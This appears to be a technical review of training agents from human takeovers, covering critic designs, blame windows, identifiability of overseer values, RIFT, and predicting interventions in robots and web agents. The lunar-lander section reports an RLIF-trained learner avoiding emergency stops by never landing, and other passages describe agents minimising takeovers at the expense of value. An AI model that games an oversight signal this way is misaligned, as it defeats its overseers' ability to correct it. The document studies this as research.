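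Q-OIL prevents this with two networks that estimate action values, known as critics. The task critic learns from the task reward alone:

task critic's target = task reward + γ × task critic's value of the next action

The optimistic critic includes the bonus for the current step but takes the value of later steps from the task critic:

optimistic critic's target = task reward + bonus + γ × task critic's value of the next action

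The robot improves its policy using the optimistic critic and a small incentive to copy the corrections. Each corrective step is now worth an extra 0.5, and cutting the corner gains nothing because the task critic excludes the bonus.

In a 20-by-20 grid, a single critic spread the bonus to every state the agent had visited, and the agent got stuck before reaching its goal. With two critics, values rose towards the goal and the agent reached it. On simulated robot tasks, two critics gave stable results for bonuses from 0.01 to 0.5, while results with one critic got worse as the bonus grew.

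In tests with real people, Q-OIL did better than all the baselines on the two simulated tasks. A two-armed robot then learned to put a bottle in a backpack's side pocket and to pour coffee beans from a test tube. With Q-OIL, it completed the whole bottle task in 50% of trials and the whole coffee task in 70%. With a method that had the same copying incentive but no bonus, it completed them in 0% and 30%. The coffee figures come from only ten trials per method.

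The bonus fades slowly as takeovers become rarer, because training samples the stored steps at random. If the overseer drives for 2,000 of the first 10,000 steps and never again, corrective steps still make up 4% of the data after 50,000 steps.

Q-OIL uses the task reward to find the mistake in the alley. Suppose delivery from the alley's entrance takes 30 steps by the street and 70 by way of the dead end. With γ = 0.99 and a reward of 1 on delivery, driving past is worth 0.74 and turning in is worth 0.49. The cart can learn this without a record of the takeover, but someone has to supply the task reward, which RLIF and EIL don't need.

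### How wrong blame shows in the driving

When a method assigns too little blame, the agent gets better at recovering from mistakes but keeps making them. For example, the toy car trained with HG-DAgger weaved. Spencer and colleagues attribute EIL's smoother steering partly to the window, which marked the car's own swerves towards the wall as bad. In a log, the problem appears as takeovers that keep clustering in the same place from one round to the next.

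Too much blame makes the agent avoid harmless behaviour. The cart might slow down or take detours on stretches where nobody has taken over, because they resemble the approach to a place where somebody did. If the agent instead returns to the kind of trouble that makes the overseer take over, it has probably given the failure some of the credit for the overseer's corrections.

### Choosing a window

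Window lengths should be set in seconds or metres and then converted to steps, because the duration of a step varies between systems. The 15 steps used in Sirius last about two seconds, and the four predicted steps that worked best in the driving simulator last 0.4 seconds. On the cart, 15 steps would last 7.5 seconds, and 0.4 seconds is less than one step.

How far back to assign blame depends on how long a mistake takes to become visible. With a simulator, an engineer can restart the drive from earlier and earlier states, with a good driver in control, to find the latest state from which that driver avoids the takeover. In the alley, that state is the entrance, at step 10. Without a simulator, the overseer can watch the recording and point to the step where things went wrong, though they will know more than the agent did at the time.

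If these distances vary a lot, no single window will fit them all. A window long enough for the alley would also cover ten seconds of good driving before every cut corner. Carrying the penalty back through the values suits this case better, provided the discount factor γ is high enough. γ has to be at least about 0.966 for a mistake 20 steps back to keep half the penalty or more.

A modeller who prefers a window can combine EIL's approach with Sirius's, marking only the last step or two as bad and giving no weight to the rest of the uncertain stretch. The window should also extend back no further than the most recent return of control. Otherwise, if the overseer hands the cart back and takes over again five steps later, a 15-step window would include the overseer's own driving.

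Whatever the starting guess, the engineer should train agents with several horizon lengths and compare how well they drive without an overseer, as Cai and colleagues did. In their tests, horizons from 3 to 5 steps all did well, which suggests that the length only needs to be roughly right.

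## What takeover records can and cannot reveal about values

Suppose the cart's log is unlimited, every takeover in it is correctly matched to the action that caused it, and the overseer never looks away. An engineer may still be unable to work out what the overseer values, because different values can produce the same log. Statisticians call a quantity identifiable if unlimited data would determine its value. Much of what a modeller wants to know about an overseer isn't identifiable from takeovers alone.

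### What a hard threshold leaves open

An overseer has only a stop button and follows the basic rule exactly. At the blind corner, they let the cart go slow and wide, keep steady or go fast, but stop it whenever it cuts the corner. Each of the four overseers below would produce that log.

| Cart's action | Log | Original values | Reordered | Flattened | Doubled |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slow and wide | silence | 9.0 | 8.0 | 9.0 | 18.0 |
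| Steady | silence | 8.6 | 8.6 | 9.0 | 17.2 |
| Fast | silence | 8.0 | 9.0 | 9.0 | 16.0 |
| Cut the corner | takeover | 6.5 | 6.5 | 7.0 | 13.0 |
| Tolerance B | | 1.5 | 1.5 | 1.5 | 3.0 |

The overseer with the reordered values most prefers going fast. The log is consistent with all six rankings of the three accepted actions, and with a three-way tie. A learner can conclude that the overseer values cutting the corner less than the other three actions and finds it unacceptable.

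The log doesn't determine the tolerance either. With the original values, any B from 1.0 up to just under 2.5 gives the same entries. The last column shows that doubling every value along with B also changes nothing. *Smoothed quantile regression processes for binary response models* (2013) explains that multiplying a hidden quantity by a positive number never changes whether it is above zero. Here the hidden quantity is g − B.

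The log contains nothing about actions the cart never took. If the cart has never mounted the kerb, the learner has no evidence about whether the value of doing so is above or below the threshold.

More varied driving does help show how the overseer weighs speed against lost view. Suppose the value gap is a weighted sum of the cart's speed above walking pace and the width of view it gives up by hugging the wall. If the overseer steps in at 1.5 m/s of extra speed when the view is clear, and at 0.75 m of lost view when the cart is slow, then losing a metre of view is twice as bad as an extra metre per second. The boundary reveals this ratio but not B. The weighted sum is an assumption, though. Squaring every gap and B would leave the boundary in the same place, but the modelled overseer would then mind a large gap far more than several small ones.

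### What known noise adds

A noisy overseer's takeovers reveal more, provided the modeller knows the noise distribution. Under the probit rule, with B = 1.5 and σ = 0.5, the overseer takes over on 16% of the steps in which the cart goes fast. A normal error exceeds one standard deviation 16% of the time, so the gap for going fast must be one σ below B. By the same conversion, the gap is 3σ below B for slow and wide, 2.2σ below B for steady, and 2σ above B for cutting the corner.

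The modeller can now see both the order of the actions and the spacing between them. Cutting the corner is 5σ worse than going slow and wide, and going fast is 2σ worse. If slow and wide is the overseer's preferred action, its gap is zero, so B must be 3σ. If the cart never goes slow and wide, the modeller can say only that B is at least 2.2σ, because the gap for keeping steady can't be negative.

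Takeover records let us estimate values only in units of σ, the spread of the noise in the overseer's judgement, and the records don't show how large σ is. Economists have the same difficulty with people's yes-or-no choices. Gao (2026), in *When "Normalization Without Loss of Generality" Loses Generality*, shows that the data can't separate the centre and spread of the noise from the values themselves. The centre matters for overseers too, because someone who overestimates every gap by 0.5 and tolerates a gap of 2.0 takes over exactly as often as someone who judges without bias and tolerates 1.5.

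According to Gao, such changes don't affect choice probabilities or the ratios between the weights on different features, but they do affect levels of value and percentage changes in value. Percentages are the easiest to misreport. A rise from 1°C to 11°C is 1,000% in Celsius but 3.6% in Kelvin, because the two scales put zero in different places. A modeller might report that cutting the corner is 28% worse than going slow and wide, since 2.5 is 28% of 9.0. Adding 10 to every value changes that to 13% without changing the gaps between values or the takeover log.

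The sizes of the gaps also depend on the noise model being right. The table below shows each gap as a share of the gap for cutting the corner, which removes the unit. In the third column, the overseer follows a probit model but the modeller fits a logistic curve. In the last column, the overseer also has a 2% false-alarm rate and a 5% miss rate, which the modeller leaves out.

| Cart's action | True share | Wrong curve | Constant error rates ignored |
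|---|---|---|---|
| Slow and wide | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Steady | 16% | 23% | 5% |
| Fast | 40% | 48% | 30% |
| Cut the corner | 100% | 100% | 100% |

The order is right in every column, because a worse action leads to more takeovers under all of these models. The distances are wrong in the last two columns, and more data wouldn't correct them. Distances also come out wrong when σ varies between situations. If σ doubles at dusk, the takeover rate for going fast rises from 16% to 31%. A modeller who assumes constant σ will conclude that the gap has grown from 1.0 to 1.25, although the overseer sees less well and minds speed no more than before.

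A modeller can also use weaker assumptions. *Using SVM to Estimate and Predict Binary Choice Models* (2026) restates conditions from the econometricians Manski and Horowitz. The main one is that the error is equally likely to be positive or negative. When the value is a weighted sum of features, the weights can then be identified, though only up to a common multiple, without assuming a particular shape for the error. For the cart, this gives the relative weights of speed and view, and places the threshold where the overseer takes control half the time. An overseer who misses 30% of steps would take control only 35% of the time at that point, so inattention would break this method too.

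Even with the right model, rare takeovers give a poor estimate of an action's value to the overseer. The overseer would need to watch the cart go slow and wide for about an hour to produce ten takeovers, so a modeller can estimate the value of "fast" much more accurately than that of "slow and wide".

### The reward behind the gaps

A modeller often wants the reward function as well as the values, to train the cart somewhere else. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2022) gives a way to tell whether the data suffice. It groups together all the reward functions that would produce the same data, however much data were collected. The remaining ambiguity matters only if reward functions in the group give different answers to the modeller's question. The four overseers in the first table are interchangeable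 for predicting takeovers at that corner, but not for choosing how the cart should drive.

Skalse and colleagues didn't analyse takeovers, but they did analyse a related case where a person compares two stretches of behaviour and says which is better. If the person never errs, the comparisons reveal only the order of the values. If the person follows the Boltzmann model with a known β, the comparisons also reveal the sizes of the differences. Someone with β = 1 who compares the steady approach (8.6) with the fast one (8.0) picks the steady one 65% of the time, and only a difference of 0.6 gives that percentage. Noisy comparisons are therefore more informative than perfect ones. Skalse and colleagues warn that this depends very heavily on the exact form of the noise and on having unlimited data. Under many other kinds of noise, the comparisons wouldn't reveal the sizes.

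A learner can infer less from takeovers than from comparisons, because the overseer weighs steady and fast each against the overseer's own alternative, not against each other. The same unknown tolerance is added every time.

Even if a learner knew every gap exactly, different rewards could have produced them. For example, a reward could add a bonus of 4.5 for arriving at the corner and a penalty of 5 for leaving it. With γ = 0.9, the two cancel out for any cart on its way there. At the corner itself, all four values fall by 5, to 4.0, 3.6, 3.0 and 1.5, so the gaps stay the same. Researchers call this potential shaping. It never changes which way of driving is best, so a modeller who only wants a good policy can ignore it.

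A change in how the reward is spread over outcomes is more dangerous. One overseer might object to cutting the corner because there is a 10% chance of meeting a pedestrian, which they count as a loss of 25. Another might dislike the manoeuvre itself and count a loss of 2.5 every time. Both have a gap of 2.5, so they produce the same log, noisy or not. On a street closed to pedestrians, the first overseer would let the cart cut the corner and the second would still take over.

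Skalse and colleagues prove a general version of this. Wherever an action has different effects in a new environment than in the old one, then for any expected reward we choose, some reward function fits the old data perfectly and gives the action that expected reward in the new environment. The result holds for everything a learner could calculate from action values, so it covers takeovers under the gap rule. It assumes that the reward may depend on the state an action leads to, as a reward for not hitting people must.

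### Takeover-free driving as a face

Many methods train the agent to avoid takeovers without learning the overseer's values. In *The Geometry of Learning to Avoid Interventions*, Pronovost and colleagues use a picture to show what that objective determines.

They describe each policy by its occupancy measure, d(s,a), the share of its time that the agent spends taking action a in state s, with later steps counting for less. The occupancy measures that policies can achieve form a polytope, a solid with flat sides. For the cart at the corner, ignoring everything else, this solid is a pyramid with four vertices. Each vertex stands for always choosing one of the four actions, and the points in between stand for mixtures.

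Let φ(s,a) be the probability that the overseer takes over after action a in state s. The rate of takeovers is then

I(d) = sum over s and a of d(s,a) × φ(s,a)

The takeover rate is a weighted sum, so it changes linearly along any straight line through the solid. The policies that share the lowest takeover rate therefore form a face, which can be a corner, an edge, a flat side or, if φ is the same everywhere, the whole solid.

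| Tolerance of the cart's overseer | Actions free of takeovers | Face | Most value lost on the face |
|---|---|---|---|
| B = 0.3 | slow and wide | a point | 0 |
| B = 0.5 | slow and wide, steady | an edge | 0.4 |
| B = 1.5 | all but cutting the corner | a triangle | 1.0 |
| B = 3 | all four | the whole pyramid | 2.5 |

In Pronovost and colleagues' terms, an overseer's takeovers are more informative when they leave a smaller face. The last column gives a practical measure of this. If no two policies on the face differ by more than ε in true reward, then any method that picks a policy from it comes within ε of the best policy there. With a large face, whichever policy a method picks, another policy on the same face is better under some reward. The proof places a reward on one state and action where the two policies spend different amounts of time.

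The pyramid leaves out later consequences, which make the face smaller than φ alone suggests. Pronovost and colleagues call an action feasible if some policy with the minimum number of takeovers uses it. In the alley from the earlier example, the turn at the entrance has φ = 0 because the overseer doesn't know about the wall, but it is infeasible because every way of driving on ends in a takeover. If some policy avoids takeovers entirely, an agent avoids them exactly when it never takes an infeasible action. The good-enough region therefore contains actions that a takeover-free cart must avoid, and φ alone doesn't identify them. To find them, a learner has to work backwards from the wall, ruling out each action that leads only to actions already ruled out. But if the overseer wouldn't mind the cart standing in the alley for ever, turning in and parking would count as takeover-free.

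With the noisy probit overseer, the cart's takeover rate is lowest for slow and wide, at 0.1%, so the face shrinks to a single point even with B = 1.5. Avoiding takeovers is still not the same as driving well. Ten steady steps lose 4.0 in value and lead to about 0.14 takeovers on average, while cutting the corner once loses 2.5 and leads to about 0.98. An agent that only minimized takeovers would choose the ten steady steps, despite the greater loss in value.

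### The lander that never landed

Pronovost and colleagues studied how an agent behaves when the overseer is strict in some situations and relaxed in others. In a simulated lunar lander, they plotted an expert policy's flights and drew zones that the expert never entered, such as coming down too fast near the ground. A program then pressed the emergency stop whenever the learner entered one.

The learner trained with RLIF avoided these stops by never landing. Hovering is on the face because no zone covers it. The policies also varied a lot between training runs, as expected when the objective doesn't distinguish between so many of them.

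Their own method, Residual Intervention Fine-Tuning (RIFT), adds a prior policy, π₀, which is what the agent did before anyone supervised it. In their experiments, this came from behavioural cloning. RIFT minimises

takeovers + ω × (divergence of the new policy from π₀)

where the divergence is the Kullback–Leibler kind, a standard measure of how far one set of probabilities departs from another, and ω sets its weight. If the prior policy leads to more takeovers than necessary, RIFT's best policy always leads to fewer than the prior, for any positive ω. That guarantee is about takeovers rather than reward. As ω shrinks towards zero, the result approaches the one policy on the face that is closest to the prior.

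At the cart's corner, the formula gives each action a probability proportional to π₀(a) × exp(−φ(a)/ω). Suppose the prior cart goes slow and wide 20% of the time, keeps steady 30%, goes fast 10% and cuts the corner 40%, and the overseer stops it only when it cuts the corner. With ω = 0.5, the cart still cuts the corner 8% of the time. With ω = 0.1, it almost never does, and it goes slow and wide 33% of the time, keeps steady 50% and goes fast 17%. RIFT has kept the prior's proportions among these three actions. The overseer would rather the cart went slow and wide every time, but neither the stops nor the prior contained that information.

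Over a whole drive, the same objective is equivalent to reinforcement learning with a reward of −φ + ω ln π₀(a) at each step, plus a bonus for keeping the choice of action varied. RIFT optimises this with residual Q-learning, which adjusts an existing policy to a new reward without knowing its original one. If the prior's log-probabilities differ from the true reward by at most ε on every feasible action, the average loss per step is at most 2ε + ln(number of actions). With four actions and a perfect match, this bound is still 1.39, more than the difference of 1.0 between the best and worst accepted actions at the corner. The logarithmic term comes from deliberately varying the actions, and it disappears if the true task also rewards variety.

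In reinforcement learning, a final step normally has no future value, so a learner that treats an emergency stop as the end of the task loses all the reward it could have earned afterwards. In a test where stops carried no penalty, this loss alone made the lander avoid them above all else, and its success rate collapsed. RIFT therefore ends the run at a stop but still counts the estimated value of the next state.

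#### The tests

The main overseer in the experiments was a program that applied the gap rule with action values from an optimal policy. Pronovost and colleagues trained agents on the lunar lander, a two-legged walker and Half Cheetah, a simulated running robot, and tested each agent without an overseer. On the lander they set B to 5, 3 and 1. RIFT did better than RLIF throughout, and its lead was largest when B was high and the prior was good. In Half Cheetah, RLIF's robot bounced and moved forward slowly, while RIFT's ran faster.

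They also broke the model's assumptions by delaying stops by a fixed number of steps, adding needless stops, and having the overseer miss steps at random.

| Overseer | Success rate, RLIF | Success rate, RIFT |
|---|---|---|
| Stops on time | 62% | 99% |
| Stops 8 steps late | 27% | 100% |
| Stops 32 steps late | 1% | 99% |
| Needless stop in 80% of runs | 47% | 92% |
| Needless stop in 99% of runs | 59% | 61% |
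| Misses 80% of steps that call for a stop | 31% | 99% |
| Misses 99% of steps that call for a stop | 20% | 95% |

The RLIF figures have margins of error of up to 27 points. Needless stops harm RIFT more than missed ones, because a missed stop only weakens the average penalty for a bad step, while a needless stop ends the run and hides whatever would have come next. When almost every run has a needless stop, RIFT's advantage disappears.

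The result for missed steps looks better than it would with a human overseer. The program missed each step independently, whereas a person who looks away may miss the whole episode. Even at a miss rate of 99%, the program would stop a lander that misbehaved for 50 steps about 40% of the time.

Two more tests show what the prior contributes. In the first, the program stopped the lander for descending at speeds the expert used. RIFT's lander learned to come down very slowly, and when it missed the pad, it circled back to try again. Neither the expert nor the prior had ever done this. In the second, Pronovost and colleagues built a prior from the takeover signal alone. It succeeded in nearly half its runs, and RIFT barely changed that rate.

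The weight ω needs little tuning, since results stayed close to the best over a ten- to hundredfold range. No human took part in the experiments. Pronovost and colleagues explain that they couldn't have controlled how informative a person's takeovers were, and they leave real overseers to future work. The study shows how much depends on the size of the face, but it doesn't measure how large a face real overseers' takeovers leave.

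### What narrows the possibilities

#### Corrective actions

A correction to slow and wide rules out the reordered values in the first table, though steady and fast can still swap places.

Corrections are more informative when they vary. If the overseer is Boltzmann, as in MILE, the relative frequencies of their corrections give the gaps in action value in units of 1/β. Takeovers give the same gaps in units of σ, so the two together give the size of σ relative to 1/β, but not the absolute size of either. Skalse and colleagues prove that combining two sources reduces the ambiguity whenever neither contains all the information in the other. They add that most sources leave similar ambiguities in any one environment, and that data from several environments might help more. For example, an overseer's behaviour on an empty street at night would show whether they fear hitting a pedestrian or dislike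 the manoeuvre itself.

#### A prior policy

A prior adds what was in its own training data, such as how to land, but no evidence about the overseer. The overseer's takeovers then rule out unwanted behaviour. A prior works best when the original behaviour was mostly right.

#### Varied takeover costs

An experimenter who can change the price of taking over can solve the unit problem directly, without a noise model. Suppose the cart's overseer follows the hard rule and pays a fee for each takeover, which raises their tolerance by one unit per euro. With a fee of €1.00, they stop taking over when the cart cuts the corner. If the experimenter instead pays them for takeovers, they start taking over on "fast" once the payment passes €0.50, on "steady" past €1.10, and on a cart that is driving perfectly past €1.50. B is therefore worth €1.50, and the gaps are €0.40 for steady, €1.00 for fast and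 €2.50 for cutting the corner.

Economists use prices in the same way. In Gao's account of demand models, a change in welfare expressed in money doesn't depend on the arbitrary unit of utility, because that unit cancels against the weight on price. *Identification and estimation of multinomial choice models with latent special covariates* (2018) shows that if an observed quantity such as the fee varies over an unlimited range, a noisy chooser's choices reveal the whole distribution of the hidden value, whatever its shape. If the fees span only a few cents, the modeller must again assume the distribution's shape.

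The fee has to change only the price of a takeover, not how closely the overseer watches. An overseer who earns money for takeovers may watch more closely, and one who pays for each may resent it and stop watching. Making the joystick stiffer is a more natural way to discourage takeovers, but nobody knows how many units of value the extra effort is worth. It would therefore show which gaps in value are larger, but not by how much.

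#### A task reward

If someone can write down a reward for the task, takeovers only have to show what to avoid. Ainsworth, Barnes and Srinivasa (2019), in *Mo' States Mo' Problems*, train agents this way. The agent earns the ordinary task reward until it leaves a permitted set of states, at which point the run ends with no further reward. A lander that hovered forever could stay within the permitted set, but it would not earn the reward for landing.

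They also bound the harm from an overseer who is too strict. If the reward per step lies between 0 and 1 and a run has H steps, the best policy under the stops falls short of the expert by at most

H × (sum of h(s) over the forbidden states)

where h(s) is the chance that the expert visits state s during a run. If the expert never goes to the forbidden states, the stops cost nothing. Suppose a cart's overseer forbids two spots that a good driver passes on 1% of drives each. On a drive of 60 steps, the loss is then at most 1.2 out of a possible 60. In exchange, the agent has fewer states to explore. On a slippery grid world, learners with stops needed far fewer attempts and lost little in the end.

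*Safe Reinforcement Learning Using Advantage-Based Intervention* (2021) divides the work similarly. A backup policy takes over when the agent's proposed action is less safe than the backup's, and the agent receives a penalty of −1. Apart from that penalty, the agent pursues a high return on the task.

An agent maximizing a task reward picks the accepted action that earns the most reward, which may not be the one the overseer prefers. If the cart is rewarded for delivering parcels quickly, it will pick "fast" at the corner, which the overseer likes least of the three actions they let pass.

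## Testing the model against recorded takeovers

A fitted threshold model assigns a takeover probability to each step of a log, so a modeller can test it on logs not used for fitting. A careful modeller fits the model to some people and tasks, tests it on others, and compares it with a random model that takes over as often as people do. Scoring the predictions is difficult because most steps contain no takeover.

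### Why accuracy misleads

Suppose the cart's overseer, with B = 1.5 and σ = 0.5, watches 1,000 steps. The cart goes slow and wide in 500 of them, keeps steady in 350, goes fast in 100 and cuts the corner in 50. Under the probit rule, the overseer takes over about once when the cart goes slow and wide, 5 times when it keeps steady, 16 times when it goes fast and 49 times when it cuts the corner, or 71 times in total. A model that always predicts no takeover is right 92.9% of the time, although it contains no information about the overseer.

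Precision is the share of predicted takeovers that happened, and recall is the share of actual takeovers that the model predicted. The last two rows of the table use the overseer's true probabilities, each with a different cutoff for predicting a takeover.

| Model | Steps flagged | Correct flags | Precision | Recall | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always predicts silence | 0 | 0 | – | 0% | 92.9% |
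| Random, at the true takeover rate | 71 | 5 | 7% | 7% | 86.8% |
| Probit, flags steps above 50% | 50 | 49 | 98% | 69% | 97.7% |
| Probit, flags steps above 10% | 150 | 65 | 43% | 92% | 90.9% |

The model in the last row predicts 65 of the 71 takeovers but is less accurate than the model that always predicts silence. In the third row, the modeller knows the overseer's values, tolerance and noise exactly but still misses 22 takeovers, because noise triggered them at small gaps. Low recall alone therefore doesn't refute a threshold model.

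Precision and recall depend on the cutoff, and they don't measure how far each predicted probability is from it. Suppose a second modeller believes that B is 1.1. At a cutoff of 50%, this model flags the same 50 steps and gets the same precision and recall, but it predicts 42 takeovers on "fast" and 28 on "steady", where the log has 16 and 5. The modeller can find this error by checking calibration, which means grouping steps by predicted probability and comparing the average prediction in each group with how often the overseer took over. Calibration matters most when the model will be used in place of a person, since a badly calibrated simulated overseer takes over too often or too rarely.

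### Predicting takeovers from web agents

Guo, Arangarajan and colleagues (2026), in *Modeling Distinct Human Interaction in Web Agents*, trained language models to predict at each step whether a user would intervene on an agent that clicks and types in a web browser. Twenty people first did 20 tasks each with the agent. Half the tasks were assigned, such as finding a return flight within a budget, and participants chose the rest. The agent highlighted each action before carrying it out, and the user could let it proceed, pause it or take over.

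The test set had 251 steps, and a human took over at 37 of them. The counts below follow from the published rates. F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, so it is low whenever either is low.

| Model | Steps flagged | Correct flags | Accuracy | F1 | Timing score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always predicts silence | 0 | 0 | 85.3% | 0 | 0 |
| Always predicts a takeover | 251 | 37 | 14.7% | 0.26 | 0.15 |
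| Claude 4 Sonnet, untrained on this task | 67 | 12 | 68.1% | 0.23 | 0.29 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, two examples and reasoning | 95 | 21 | 64.1% | 0.32 | 0.24 |
| Gemma 27B, trained on the logs | 16 | 8 | 85.3% | 0.30 | 0.30 |

The trained Gemma model is exactly as accurate as a model that always predicts silence, because it correctly predicted takeovers at eight steps and raised false alarms at eight others. Guo and colleagues report that training improved accuracy by 61.4 to 63.4 percentage points. Before training, Gemma predicted a takeover at nearly nine steps in ten and was right 23.9% of the time, so training mostly taught it that takeovers are rare.

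It did learn something more, since half of its flags were correct when only 15% of steps had a takeover. But it found just 8 of the 37 takeovers, and with so few cases its true recall could plausibly be anywhere from 11% to 37%. Gemini has a slightly higher F1 because it flagged six times as many steps. Which model is better depends on whether it is worse to miss a takeover or to ask the user a needless question.

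The timing score gives partial credit for nearly flagging the right step. For each takeover it is

S(c − 0.2 × sum of d²)/S(1), where S(x) = 1/(1 + exp(−x))

Here c is 1 if the model flagged the takeover step and 0 if it didn't, and d is the distance in steps from the takeover to each false flag before it. A model that flags the takeover step and the one before it scores 0.94. If the false flag comes three steps before the takeover, the score falls to 0.42. As printed, the formula would give 0.68 to a model that never flags, but the published score for that model is 0, so the actual calculation presumably gives no credit for a missed takeover.

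A graded score is useful for robots because overseers take time to react. If a rule flags the step where the cart cuts the corner and the overseer moves the joystick three steps later, counting step by step gives one false alarm and one miss. Reaction delay explains less of the poor result for web agents, because they took about 13 seconds per step and showed each action in advance.

Many takeovers corrected an error or freed an agent that was repeating itself, as a threshold model would predict, but participants' reasons for others suggest different explanations. Some people took over to solve a captcha, or stopped the agent before it tried a task it had failed at earlier. Others hadn't specified a preference, such as a brand of toothpaste, until they saw the agent choose, so their instructions are a poor guide to the values behind the takeover.

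Guo and colleagues also built the predictor into an agent that asks for help only when it expects a takeover. Sixteen people rated this agent 36.8% higher on average than an earlier group had rated the original. The ratings came from separate sessions with mostly different people, and an agent can be rated higher because it interrupts less, even if it still misses most of the moments when people would have stepped in.

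### Testing on new people and new tasks

Guo and colleagues divided their data by run, so the same person's runs could appear in both the training and the test data. This measures how well a model predicts people whose other runs were used to fit it. Testing how well a model predicts new overseers requires holding out all the data from some participants.

A model fitted to the cart's tolerant overseer (B = 1.5) predicts a takeover on 16% of fast steps, but a strict overseer with B = 0.5 would take over on 84% of them. The modeller can run two tests. The first keeps B at 1.5 and predicts the strict overseer's takeovers, which shows whether one tolerance fits everybody. The second refits B on the strict overseer's first few drives, then predicts the rest. If the model fails the first test but passes the second, it has the right form and only needs a different value of B for the new overseer.

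Holding out whole tasks tests whether a tolerance and noise scale fitted to some tasks also work on others. In MILE, Korkmaz and Bıyık needed different settings for each task.

Guo and colleagues sorted their participants into four groups by how often they intervened, how much they did, how late in the run they did it and whether they gave control back. One group intervened rarely and late, then usually finished the task themselves. Models trained further on one group's data generally predicted the timing of that group's interventions best. The exception was the late-intervening group, whose data had only 11 takeover steps. A model trained on a group that intervened frequently predicted their timing better than the model trained on their own data.

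The fourth group almost never intervened, so Guo and colleagues left it out of both training and testing. A deployed model will also have users like these, and it should almost always predict that they won't take over. Because the test excludes them, it can't measure how often the model would interrupt them unnecessarily.

There may also be a limit to how well any model can predict one person's interventions from another's. Modgil (2026), in *The Saturation Trap and the Subjectivity of Intervention Timing*, asked three people to read a 56-action recording of a coding agent's work and mark where someone should have intervened. Given the same written instructions, they marked 8, 6 and 15 actions, and there was no action that all three marked.

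The first two people agreed on 86% of actions, but mainly because both left most actions unmarked. Cohen's κ, which is 0 for chance-level agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, was 0.35 for this pair and 0.09 and −0.18 for the other two pairs. The first person's marks, treated as predictions of the second's, had a precision of 38% and a recall of 50%.

This is weak evidence about overseers because it comes from one recording, and the readers weren't in charge of the agent and stepping in had no downside for them. One of them first marked 53 of the 56 actions and had to start again after a clearer briefing, so the instructions may have been part of the problem. Still, measuring agreement between people takes little effort, and without it a modeller can't tell whether the model is bad or people's decisions are unpredictable.

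Modgil's detector shows another way for a threshold to fail such a test. It added up signs of frustration in the agent's record and fired when the total passed a fixed level. In five recordings the total passed that level within 21 actions and never fell back below it. Modgil later found that the program had no working way to lower the total, so the program, not the agents' behaviour, kept the alarm on. An overseer model that accumulates evidence should also be checked to see that it stops predicting a takeover when the driving improves.

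### Eight people and a stalled robot

Teegavarapu and colleagues ran the study that most directly tests a threshold on action value. Eight people experienced in remotely controlling robots supervised a simulated arm as it learned to lift a block, move a can and fit a square nut over a peg. They watched two camera views and could take over with a 3D mouse. Each person supervised all three tasks, which produced 24 training runs and about 200,000 recorded steps.

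Teegavarapu and colleagues judged the robot's actions using value functions from agents they had trained on each task until the agents stopped improving. The value of the robot's action relative to the best action hardly differed when people took over, although it should be clearly lower if they follow a gap or ratio rule. The recent change in the value of the state, however, was lower before takeovers for every participant and on every task.

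Part of the reason is how discounting works over long tasks. Suppose the only reward is 1 for finishing, γ is 0.99, and the robot can move one step towards or away from the goal. As before, each extra step to the goal then multiplies the value by γ.

| Robot's behaviour | Value of one action, relative to the best action | Value of the state, relative to nine steps earlier |
|---|---|---|
| Heads straight for the goal | 1.00 | 1.09 |
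| Stands still | 0.99 | 1.00 |
| Backs away | 0.98 | 0.91 |

The programmed overseer of Luo and colleagues, with its ratio of 0.97, would take over from a robot that backed away for an hour only through its random errors, though a person would notice within seconds. An error of two or three percent in the estimated values could also hide every difference in the middle column, while most of the differences in the last column would still be visible.

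#### The progress rule

Teegavarapu and colleagues therefore built a simulated overseer that looks at progress, meaning how the value of the state has changed over a window of recent steps:

P(takeover) = 0.599 if progress over the last 9 steps is below −0.158, and 0.377 otherwise

They searched windows of 1 to 32 steps and thresholds from −0.5 to 0.5 and chose the pair with the best F1, avoiding accuracy for the reason given above. The fitted threshold is negative, so the rule predicts a takeover only when the value falls. A robot that stands still makes zero progress and stays above the threshold, even though the rule is meant to detect stalling.

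The rule differs less from the basic threshold rule than it may seem. In a task like the one in the table, with no reward until the end and no chance events,

g(s,a) = V(s) − γV(s′)

where s′ is the next state. Over nine steps, the value therefore rises by the amount that discounting adds as the goal gets nearer, minus the sum of the nine gaps, with slightly more weight on the earlier ones. A floor on progress is thus close to a ceiling on the total of recent gaps. It is still a threshold on value, applied to a stretch of behaviour instead of a single action, much as in the accumulation models of driving.

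#### How well it predicts

The first two columns of numbers below are the published results on held-out data. The others are calculated using the takeover rate of 8.4%. That rate comes from the random rule's precision, because random flags are correct as often as takeovers occur.

| Rule | Precision | Recall | Steps flagged | F1 | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always silence | – | 0 | 0% | – | 92% |
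| Random, at the human rate | 0.08 | 0.08 | 8% | 0.08 | 85% |
| Value of the single action | 0.11 | 0.45 | 33% | 0.18 | 66% |
| Progress | 0.18 | 0.61 | 29% | 0.27 | 73% |

The random rule's recall is low partly because it flags so few steps. A random rule that flagged 29% of steps, as the progress rule does, would find 29% of the takeovers. The progress rule finds 61%, about twice as many. The rule based on single actions finds 1.4 times as many as a random rule that flags the same share of steps. Progress is clearly the better predictor, but more than four in five of its flags are wrong. Some of these wrong flags probably fall a few steps before the person took over.

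Calibration is worse. On the held-out data, people took over at about 18% of the steps the rule flagged and 5% of the others, while the simulated overseer uses probabilities of 60% and 38%. If it samples a takeover decision at every step, it has a more than 90% chance of taking over within five steps even when the robot is doing well. These probabilities would make sense only if the simulator checked for a takeover much less often.

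#### What the study can't settle

Participants stepped in when they judged that the robot was failing or making too little progress. They may have chosen this criterion themselves or taken it from the briefing. If the briefing mentioned progress, the result partly reflects people following instructions. Overseers told to "stop it before it breaks something" might have responded to single dangerous actions instead. The study also had few situations like the cart's blind corner, where one bad action matters a great deal, because nothing in the three tasks could hurt anyone and the starting positions and goals were fixed.

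The values also came from the trained agents rather than the participants. By these values, 30% of corrections moved the robot further from success, and the average corrective action tripled the remaining time to the goal. One small movement can rarely add that much time unless the goal is very close or the robot drops something. Some of this probably reflects errors in the value networks on movements that a trained agent would never make. The same errors would make the comparison of single actions at takeovers less reliable.

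The result is therefore strong evidence against simulating overseers with a trained agent's action values, which is how researchers have mostly used the rule. It is weaker evidence about whether people compare actions using their own values. To test that directly, researchers could ask participants to compare pairs of actions while away from the controls, estimate each person's values from the answers, and then predict that person's takeovers.

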